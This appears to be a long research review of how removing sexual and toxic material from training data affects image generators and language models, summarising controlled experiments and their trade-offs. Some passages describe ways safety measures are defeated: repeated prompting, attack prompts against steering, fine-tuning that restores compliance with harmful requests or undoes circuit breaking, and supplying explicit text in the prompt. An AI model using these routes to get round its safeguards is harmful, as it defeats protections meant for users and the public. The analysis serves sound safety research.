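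If a classifier produces more false positives for one group, a developer could set a higher threshold for that group. This would make the error rates more equal if the classifier gives all pictures of women higher scores, explicit or not. If the classifier is instead worse at telling explicit pictures of women from harmless ones, a higher threshold would save some beach photos but also leave in more pornography that shows women. To find out which is true, the developer needs labelled explicit pictures as well as harmless ones.

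Separate thresholds also require a label for every person in the corpus. Girrbach and colleagues' software labelled apparent gender with 97% accuracy on its test set. But when two people labelled race and ethnicity, they agreed only moderately (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and a picture doesn't show how someone identifies. Retraining the classifier with more harmless pictures of women avoids having to label the whole corpus, because the developer needs labels only for the training examples.

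Narrower categories, like the graphic sexual content that OpenAI targeted for DALL·E 3, reduce mistaken removals without requiring people to be labelled by group. For text, a category such as HarmFormer's "Topical" can keep a page about gay relationships or sexual health in the corpus. But narrower categories also leave in mildly sexualised pictures of women, which are part of what defenders of filtering want to remove.

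Reweighting lets a developer keep a strict filter, and it works whether the filter removed a group's data by mistake or because the data was sexually explicit. It suits a moderate loss spread across many kinds of picture, like the 14% fall in "woman". It does little for a group whose remaining pictures are few or all alike. The developer then has to add material, as *SoUnD Framework* suggests, or keep the sexual material and tag it. Tagging teaches the model to recognise this material and lets the developer limit how often the model produces it.

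## Effects on image generators

The clearest test of what filtering does to a model is to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered images, as OpenAI did with GLIDE. Most other evidence comes from comparing released models that differ in several ways. In May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues published the most detailed controlled test so far, which they revised in November. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which filters its own training data and provided computing power for the study.

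### One model, seven training sets

The team used PRX, an open image generator with 1.2 billion parameters, and gave every copy the same settings and amount of training. LlavaGuard classed about 96,000 of 7.94 million training images (1.2%) as unsafe. The team then made seven training sets by removing those images, repeating them, or taking smaller samples.

Each trained model made one picture for each of 10,000 prompts. A thousand of the prompts were harmless, and the other 9,000 were meant to produce unsafe pictures, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. LlavaGuard then classified the pictures, and three other classifiers did the same as a check.

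| Training images | Unsafe share | Different unsafe images | Average times each was used | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | – | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 3 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 96,000 | 13 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 26 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 256 | 23.5% |

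Removing the flagged images from the original collection cut unsafe output by about a fifth, from 20.6% to 16.6%. Raising the share of unsafe images from 1.2% to 5% increased unsafe output by 4.9 percentage points, but raising it from 5% to 9.6% added only 0.9 points.

With harmless prompts, each model made between 5 and 15 unsafe images per 1,000. The lowest and highest counts both came from models whose training data contained 9.6% unsafe images, so the differences appear to be due to chance. But 1,000 prompts are too few to detect a small effect, such as a rise from 1% to 1.5%. A rise of that size would matter to a service that makes millions of images a day.

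All four classifiers rated the filtered model safer than the unfiltered one, but their estimates of the filtered model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Results were similar for a model three times as large, which produced 16.3% unsafe output when trained on filtered data and 19.7% when trained on unfiltered data.

Training is partly random, so the team trained the 0% and 1.2% models four more times each and generated five batches of pictures with every copy. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, but single batches from the filtered models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The published table probably contains a copying error, because its first row and first column hold the same five numbers for both kinds of model. Without that row and column, the averages are 17.9% and 21.7%. The four-point gap therefore seems real, but the figure of 16.6% is only approximate.

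### Nudity and sexual content

Filtering reduced sexual images more than unsafe images in general. Nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7% of all output, and other sexual content from 3.2% to 2.4%. Together they fell by about a third, from 7.7% to 5.1%. Weapons and drugs made up the largest group of images removed from the training data, but their share of output fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%.

Across the seven models, nudity and sexual content rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a picture can be hateful because of its context. They recommend filtering most strictly for the categories that depend on specific visual knowledge.

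Nudity levelled off at about 5.1% of output from models trained on the two largest sets with added unsafe images. The team had added equal numbers of images from each unsafe category to those sets. If each category made up a ninth of the unsafe images, nudity rose only from about 0.3% of the training images to 1.1%, even though the total unsafe share rose eightfold. The plateau therefore doesn't show what would happen in a corpus that was 5% or 10% pornography.

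### Proportion against count

A training set with a larger share of unsafe images usually also has more of them, so the team compared sets that differed in only one of the two. Sets of 7.94 million and 1 million images both had a 1.2% unsafe share, but the first contained 96,000 unsafe images and the second 12,100. The models trained on them produced similar amounts of unsafe output (20.6% and 21.5%). When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million, their share rose to 9.6% and unsafe output rose to 26.2%.

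The proportion of explicit images therefore seemed to matter more than their number. This makes sense if a generator learns to imitate the mix of images it trains on. It would also mean that a filter leaving 0.2% explicit images works about as well for a billion images as for a million.

But the proportion of unsafe images also determines how often the model trains on them. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 25.6 million image views. A share of 1.2% gives about 310,000 unsafe views, and 9.6% gives about 2.5 million. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of repeated exposure.

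For the November revision, the team tried to separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of how many times the model saw them. Training for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe images doubled the number of unsafe views, but unsafe output barely changed, going from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the proportion to 1.2% without the extra training raised unsafe output from 18.4% to 20.0%. This suggests that proportion matters more than exposure, but the result comes from one training run, and the 1.6-point difference is only about twice its margin of sampling error.

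The smallest training set doesn't fit the pattern. It had the usual 1.2% share of unsafe images, but 23.5% of its model's output was unsafe, perhaps because the set had so little variety and the model trained on each image about 256 times. The higher proportions in the large sets also came from repeating the same 96,000 images. A corpus with 829,000 different unsafe images would contain many more bodies, poses and styles, and might have a larger effect.

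The team summarised its results with a curve, in which p is the percentage of unsafe training images and q the percentage of unsafe output:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The curve starts at 16.6%, reaches half of its total rise when p is 1.2%, and never exceeds 27.2%. It allows a rough estimate for the hypothetical billion-image corpus, in which 2% of the images were explicit before filtering:

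| Filter threshold | Explicit share left | Estimated unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2% | 23.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.61% | 19.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.21% | 17.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 16.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would remove another 39.2 million harmless images and reduce unsafe output by only about one point. The curve covers all nine categories and is based on little data below 1.2%, so the exact figures matter less than the shrinking benefit of each step.

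### The unsafe output that remains

The filtered training set excluded only the images that LlavaGuard had flagged. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged about 80,000 of the remaining images, or 1.0%. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too few to explain an unsafe output rate of 16.6%. But LlavaGuard had flagged only 1.2% of the original images, and removing them changed the unsafe rate by four percentage points, so the missed images could account for a few points.

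Results from a stricter filter support that estimate. When the team kept only images that all four classifiers considered safe, unsafe output fell to 13.6%. The stricter set was smaller, but the results were similar when both sets had 769,000 images. Unsafe output was then 13.8% with the strict filter and 15.3% with LlavaGuard alone.

The training images were AI-generated, mostly by FLUX models and Midjourney. The team also trained a model on 1.49 million real pictures from MONET that LlavaGuard classified as safe, and 23.1% of that model's output was unsafe, a higher share than for the model trained on the unfiltered AI-generated set. Because the team didn't train a model on an unfiltered version of the real pictures, the study doesn't show how much filtering helps with the kind of images that most developers collect from the web.

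Another possible source of unsafe output is the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image-making network. PRX uses T5-Gemma, which had already been trained on web data and stayed fixed during the experiment. In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining unsafe output to this encoder. They tested this by training PRX with the encoders from CLIP and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to lose its unsafe associations.

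| Text encoder | Unsafe output, filtered images | Unsafe output, unfiltered images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP reduced unsafe output more than filtering the training images did. The SafeCLIP model trained on unfiltered images produced less unsafe output than the T5-Gemma model trained on filtered images. The fairest comparison is with ordinary CLIP, which has the same design as SafeCLIP. Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP cut unsafe output from 14.7% to 9.6%. Filtering cut it by three to four percentage points with every encoder, so a developer can benefit from using both.

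The improvement with SafeCLIP doesn't prove that T5-Gemma was the cause, because an encoder that garbles a request for nudity would reduce nude pictures even if the image network could draw them. For the revision, the team calculated the average difference between the numbers T5-Gemma produced for safe and unsafe prompts, and removed it during image generation. Unsafe output went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error.

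The team now thinks the image network itself probably combines things it learned from harmless pictures. This is plausible, but the team reached that conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations. Removing one average difference is also a weak test of the encoder, which could carry the same information in many other ways.

Some of the output still flagged as unsafe may not be. When the filtered model was a quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged about 30% of its pictures, twice as many as at the end. LlavaGuard was probably misclassifying half-formed pictures, since the model is unlikely to have learned to draw nudity from filtered images and then forgotten it. It may have made some of the same mistakes on the finished model's failed attempts at unsafe prompts.

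Generating only one picture per prompt understates how often a persistent user can get an unsafe one. The team ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each on the filtered model. About 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and the rest did on some attempts. A user who tried each prompt 16 times would therefore have succeeded with about 43% of them.

### A model that never saw people

Removing all images of a subject, such as people, can work much better than removing only one kind, such as explicit images. *GLIDE* (2021), OpenAI's paper on the generator of that name, describes a small version trained on images without people. The team labelled several thousand random images and trained a classifier on their CLIP embeddings, setting the threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the images that showed people. The team checked the images that the classifier had passed from a sample of 1,024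 and found no people in them.

The team then tried to make the small model draw people, using prompts designed to defeat the filter, and got no recognisable humans. Nudity is harder to remove this way than people are, because a corpus without nudity still contains faces, arms, skin and people in swimwear, which a model can combine into a nude figure.

The protection weakened when the team used an unfiltered CLIP model to steer the generator, which then produced some recognisable facial expressions. This resembles the text-encoder problem, since a component trained on other data can supply part of what the filter removed. The added risk was small here because the same CLIP model did about as well with another generator that was already public.

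Few customers would want a general image generator that can't draw people, and the filtering also made the small model worse at drawing things the filters had not targeted. It drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on the full dataset. The paper suggests this was because the filtered model had less training data.

### Fine-tuning after filtering

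Developers usually fine-tune an image generator before release to make its pictures more attractive. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 pictures from the Alchemist collection, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe, unsafe output rose in every model.

Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on filtered images and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the one trained on the original collection, so the benefit of filtering shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. Measured against the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images, the benefit shrank less, from 9.8 points to 6.9. With SafeCLIP, unsafe output also rose by about nine points, but it was still about six points lower than with T5-Gemma.

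The team suspects that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, so their unsafe pictures became more recognisable too. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports a similar result from a different experiment, on FLUX.1 [dev], which usually leaves out artists' signatures even when a prompt asks for one. After fine-tuning on images with no signatures or other text, the share of portraits with signatures rose from 3% to 25%. With prompts for nudity, the original model usually produced safe pictures or unrealistic body parts, but a little fine-tuning changed that. The developer had already made the finished model safer before these experiments, so the results don't isolate the effect of filtering its data.

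Stable Diffusion 2 was an earlier sign that filtering had limits. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) tested version 2.1 on prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures and found that it still generated nudity. Creţu and colleagues cite other work that found the same problem in the 2.x models. Stability AI had loosened the filter for the last part of 2.1's training, so these results don't show what a consistently strict filter would have achieved.

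### Whether filtering lowers image quality

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering. They used three metrics. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preferences. The filtered model came last of the seven on FID and ImageReward, but the differences were tiny. Its FID was 28.1, compared with 27.9 for the unfiltered model (lower is better).

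None of these measures checks anatomy directly. The team calculated FID from 30,000 pictures of everyday scenes, and an extra finger or a badly bent knee in some of them might hardly change the score. A better test would have people count errors in bodies, especially in unusual poses.

Filtering was also unlikely to make PRX worse at drawing anatomy in this experiment. The filter removed only 1.2% of the images, and less than half of those showed nudity or sexual content. A strict filter for web images can remove much more. DataComp's flagged 14% of a sample. The training images also came from generators that had already learned to draw bodies from other data, so PRX could learn anatomy from their pictures of clothed people, even if those generators had needed nude pictures to learn it.

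In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) did find a downside when they removed much more data. They chose 11 categories to remove from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, which together made up about 38% of the images. Six categories were unsafe or restricted, covering weapons, intellectual property and children, and five were harmless subjects included as a test. None of the 11 categories covered nudity.

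Filtering cut the share of prompts that produced a forbidden subject from 56.4% to 5.9%, perhaps because some of the subjects, such as particular cartoon characters, are hard to generate without training images of them. But filtering also lowered scores on prompts for permitted subjects, from 84.2 to 79.3 on one quality test and from 5.59 to 4.79 on another. Because the filtered set was also much smaller, the comparison can't separate the effect of missing subjects from that of having fewer images.

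Sundara Rajan and colleagues also tested a way to keep the useful parts of unsafe images. Their model learns forbidden subjects in a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training, and learns everything else in shared weights. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, the allowed digits (0 to 4) were always thin, while the forbidden digits (5 to 9) could be thin or thick. After the deletion, the model could draw a thick 3, which was not in its training data, but could not draw a 7.

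On CC12M, this method recovered about 60% of the lost quality on the first test and 30% on the second. The model generated forbidden subjects for 13.3% of the prompts meant to produce them. The method's main drawback is that the developer has to keep the unsafe images and train on them. That may be acceptable for legal pornography, but it isn't an option for CSAM.

### Bodies in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3

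Users of Stable Diffusion have complained for years that filtering out nudity makes image generators worse at drawing people. Artists learn anatomy from nude models, and generators could learn it from nude images, since clothes hide how limbs join the body. Even if nude images don't help, a filter could do harm by wrongly discarding pictures of swimmers, dancers and gymnasts.

Stability AI reported that anatomy and hands improved in Stable Diffusion 2.1 after it loosened the filter on the training data. This is still the best evidence that strict filtering makes image generators worse at drawing people, but version 2.1 also had more data and more training, and either could have helped.

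Comparisons with the first Stable Diffusion are even less reliable, because version 2 also had a new text encoder. Mostaque said that cleaning the training data had reduced NSFW output, while changes in how the model handled prompts had made it harder to imitate particular artists (Fortune, 2022). A user who got worse portraits from version 2 couldn't tell which change was responsible.

The complaints increased after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users posted pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and many blamed the filtering, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024). Stability AI confirmed in its research paper that it had used NSFW detectors to remove explicit images before training. But in *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, 404 Media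 could not establish whether the filtering had caused the problem, and Stability AI did not answer its questions.

Justin Maier, who runs the model-sharing site Civitai, had made the same argument about an earlier model, SDXL. He told a reporter that leaving penises out of the training data "means that fingers look funny now". He offered no test of this, and his site hosts many models for making pornography, so he has an interest in the outcome.

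Some users found that Stable Diffusion 3 drew human bodies better when they listed NSFW terms as things the picture should not contain. A shortage of nude training pictures doesn't obviously explain this. The model's developer may have changed it after its main training to suppress nudity, and damaged its pictures of people in the process. If so, the data filter might not have caused the problem.

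In its *License Update*, Stability AI later acknowledged serious problems with body poses and with words that appeared too rarely in the training set. Strict filtering could have made some poses rare, but so could the company's choice of sources or its other filters. The statement doesn't mention NSFW filtering.

The complaints are compatible with the result from Friedrich and colleagues, because a precise filter that removes 1% of the images could be harmless even if a crude one that removes many more pictures of people does damage. A developer could test whether the kind of picture removed matters, and not only the number, by training three models on real photographs. The first would use all the photographs, the second would use only those that pass a strict NSFW filter, and the third would leave out as many pictures of people as the filter removed, chosen at random. The kind of picture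 would matter if people found the most errors in the bodies drawn by the second model.

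## Effects on language models

Developers of language models often filter out sexual text but seldom publish how this affects the model. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes removing known sexual websites and then using a classifier to discard low-quality text, including sexual content. Neither it nor the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a measured effect of filtering.

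Most experiments have filtered toxic text in general, usually with Google's Perspective API, and sexual text is only part of what the API flags. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that highly toxic web pages scored 4.6 times the average for sexually explicit content. Toxicity filters therefore remove a good deal of sexual text, but no experiment below removed sexual text alone.

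### Removing toxic pages

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. They gave each model about 100,000 prompts, generated 25 short continuations of each prompt, and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. They also had the models write without a prompt.

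| Filter | Pages kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter only | 100% | 31% | 5% | 1% |

With toxic prompts, removing the first 15% of the pages achieved about half of the total reduction in toxic continuations, and removing another 63% achieved the rest. Even with the strictest filter, the model continued 41% of toxic prompts with toxic text, probably because the prompt itself supplies the vocabulary and tone.

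The output filter did better than any of the training filters and required no retraining. The model made up to four attempts at each continuation, and a separate classifier scored them for toxicity. The filter kept the first attempt that scored as safe, or the least toxic one if none passed. However, anyone who runs an open model can leave such a filter off.

Strict filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. The usual measure is the loss, which averages how improbable the model found each token that actually came next:

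loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

At a threshold of 0.05, the loss on the least toxic pages rose from 2.30 to 2.47, which means the typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell from about 10% to 8.5%. On the most toxic pages, the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, and that probability fell from 7.3% to 3%. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Readers still found its output almost as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

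These drawbacks are weak evidence about the effects of removing pornography. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, and only 0.6% of its pages had a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more. At least 96% of the pages removed at a threshold of 0.2 therefore scored below 0.5, meaning that Perspective rated them more likely harmless than toxic.

Human ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity, but also showed that automatic scores became less reliable as toxicity fell. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged a far smaller share to be toxic when they came from a strictly filtered model. This is the base-rate problem again. Filtering had made truly toxic continuations rarer, so false positives made up a larger share of the high scores. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

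Removing text about particular groups also affected the model's predictions. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it predicted both worse, with a larger decline for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group's before filtering and the largest increase afterwards. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English, which the model already predicted badly, than on tweets in White-aligned English.

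### Producing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues tested whether a model trained on filtered data can still recognise toxic text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a version of C4 made without the blocklist, so it contained more sexual vocabulary than Welbl and colleagues' data. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive language and tested it on new ones. The table shows percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

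| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
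| C4's blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

A model trained on less toxic text produces less of it but is also worse at recognising it. Training on insults makes a model more likely to produce them, but it also teaches the model how an insult differs from a joke or a news report about abuse. Further training on labelled examples didn't close the gap in recognition.

The strictest filter halved toxic output, though, and reduced the model's ability to recognise toxic text by only about 5%. Most of that drop came from two test sets that people had written to fool classifiers, and scores on the other two fell by less than two points. A developer can also avoid part of the problem by using a separate model for moderation, as Welbl and colleagues did with their output filter. The loss matters more when a chatbot has to recognise abusive requests by itself in order to refuse them.

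The blocklist removed 21% of the data and reduced toxic output by 26%. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, achieved nearly the same reduction while removing only 14% of the data.

Question answering may have declined only because the models had less training data. But removing the 8% of data with the lowest toxicity scores slightly improved the results, so the kind of text probably matters too. Dolma's developers found that stricter filtering improved general abilities, but they deleted single sentences, whereas Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents. Longpre and colleagues also trained each model only once, so differences of a percentage point or less could be due to chance.

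Their results for books are the most relevant to sexual content. In the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, books scored highest for profanity and sexual content, partly because some have erotic subjects, but they also scored high for quality. Leaving books out of the training data reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. Filtering for quality made models more toxic. A developer who removes explicit web pages and then favours text that resembles published books may bring some sexual material back.

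### Adding toxic text on purpose

These experiments tested models straight after their main training, but developers now almost always train a model further before release. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that including some toxic text in the training data makes this further training better at correcting the model.

In one study, researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering was the most effective.

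To steer a model, the team ran labelled texts through it and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. For each head, they looked for a direction in this activity that separated toxic from harmless text. They then picked the 30 heads that best separated the two and shifted their activity away from the toxic side while the model was writing.

Steering does damage if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the directions for other concepts. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and define it for concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

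entanglement = max |v_i · v_j|

If the directions for toxicity and another concept each have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8, shifting the model one unit along toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the other concept. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. In Olmo-1B, adding 4chan posts to the training data raised the average accuracy of detecting toxicity from a single attention head by about one percentage point, and toxicity could be detected very accurately from more heads.

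The table gives average toxicity (from 0 to 100) on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for all three numbers.

| Training data and correction | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
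| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic, as expected from Longpre and colleagues' results. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At a similar loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model did much better than the C4 model on one set of prompts and slightly worse on the other. It also did better after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, but gained only a point or two from ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

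In most of these tests, the benefit peaked when 4chan posts made up around 10% of the training data. Prompts designed to overcome the steering succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% of the time against the C4 model. With 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

Whether a developer should want this depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs its own model can keep the steering on. If it publishes the weights, users can switch the steering off, leaving a model that scores 46.1 instead of the 31.2 the cleaner one would have scored. The posts also came from a political board, so the experiment applies more to hateful language than to pornography.

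### Rewriting unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the information in unsafe pages but changed how it was presented. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and used a language model to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3. For example, the model turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the data.

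All the models then had the usual safety training, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety but often weakens a model's refusals. The models then complied with this share of harmful requests:

| Training text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
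| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning labels added | about 8% |

The warning label is a special marker scattered through unsafe passages. During generation, the program discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to have the marker as their next token.

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly worse at refusing, by five points. Maini and colleagues think it was trained on too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. The safest pages may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as covering fewer subjects. The drop is small compared with the combined gain from the other steps.

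This result is compatible with the earlier ones because the studies measured different things. Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues measured what a model writes when nobody has trained it to behave in a particular way. Such a model imitates its data, so cleaner data gives cleaner text. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model keeps refusing requests after further training, which depends on recognising those requests. Li and colleagues measured both, and found that 4chan posts made the uncorrected model worse and the corrected one better.

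The two 2025 studies differ on whether a model needs to be trained on raw abuse. Li and colleagues used raw abuse, but Maini and colleagues got a large improvement from text that describes abuse without reproducing it. Rewriting suits a page on lynching because it contains history worth keeping. Much pornography contains little information worth keeping, though a developer could still turn it into examples of refusals.

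### Labels instead of deletion

Marking toxic text is an older idea. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues split their training data into 2,000-token passages and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most of the passages that scored 0.5 or more, and a sentence labeling the text non-toxic before most of those that scored below 0.1. To get non-toxic text from the finished model, they began the prompt with the non-toxic label.

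In models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, a filter that replaced the toxic passages, 4.1% of the data, with harmless ones reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 17%. Labels in the training data reduced it by 61%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 20% and 70%. Most of the labels' benefit disappeared if the prompt didn't include the label.

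Replacing toxic passages improved the models' recognition of offensive or lewd language by 2.5%. But when the team removed whole documents without replacing them, recognition fell by 8%, although the filter took out only 2.5% of the documents. This suggests that the trade-off depends partly on how a developer filters, but the 8% figure comes from a single pair of small models.

When Li and colleagues tried labels on Olmo-1B, toxicity fell by more than half on the Toxigen prompts but hardly changed on RealToxicityPrompts. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user can also get toxic text by starting a prompt with the toxic label. This could be useful for legal erotica, since one model could serve both a school and a publisher of romantic fiction, but labels give no protection if anyone can choose which one to use.

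### Filtering single tokens

If a novel has two explicit pages, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those pages or delete the entire novel. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the words and phrases about a target subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep related subjects such as biology.

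Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. They then trained models in two ways. In the first, called loss masking, the model receives the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never receives them.

For the same loss of medical ability, both ways of filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. Replacing tokens was the most effective method, and it worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. One filtered model's answer to a question about bone cysts described them as a type of bacteria.

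Rathi and Radford also found an exception to the trade-off between producing and recognising. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained on data with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and hardly ever refused ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

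A model that has never trained on medical text may still recognize it because most medical words are new to the model, so it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That doesn't work for toxicity, because abusive sentences consist largely of words that also appear in harmless ones. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar.

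Sexual content could follow either pattern, depending on the filter. If a developer removes pornography but keeps pages on anatomy and contraception, the model learns most of the vocabulary without seeing it used explicitly, as with toxicity, and may recognise explicit requests less well. If the developer removes everything about sex, the model should easily recognise and refuse explicit requests. But it would also have learned as little about contraception as Rathi and Radford's model did about bone cysts, and might give a worried patient a fluent but nonsensical answer.

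### Restoring what a filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment is the best evidence that the effects of filtering can last. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and gave the filtered models as much text as the unfiltered one. In the main phase of training they used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents. Even with the classifier added in the final phase, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

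The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to judge each answer separately, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, but they still knew less than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored nothing, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes a subject.

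Circuit breaking, however, stopped models from using a biology passage supplied with the question, whereas filtered models could easily use one. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Explicit writing would probably be easier to restore than biology, as nudity may be in images, because an erotic scene mostly needs things that a filtered corpus still contains, such as dialogue, bodies, desire and the conventions of romantic fiction. Maini and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Fine-tuning on mathematics taught their models nothing about harmful subjects but made them comply with harmful requests again, so filtering out knowledge doesn't necessarily stop a model from using what remains to comply.

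Retraining material is also easier to find for sexual content than for biology. The biology attack used text equal to about 2,000 novels, and there is far more erotic fiction than that online. Detailed knowledge of unusual practices, or slang found only on pornographic sites, may be more like biology, and a filter might keep it out for longer. A user who wants an explicit story may not need to retrain the model, because a page of erotica pasted into the prompt supplies the vocabulary and style.
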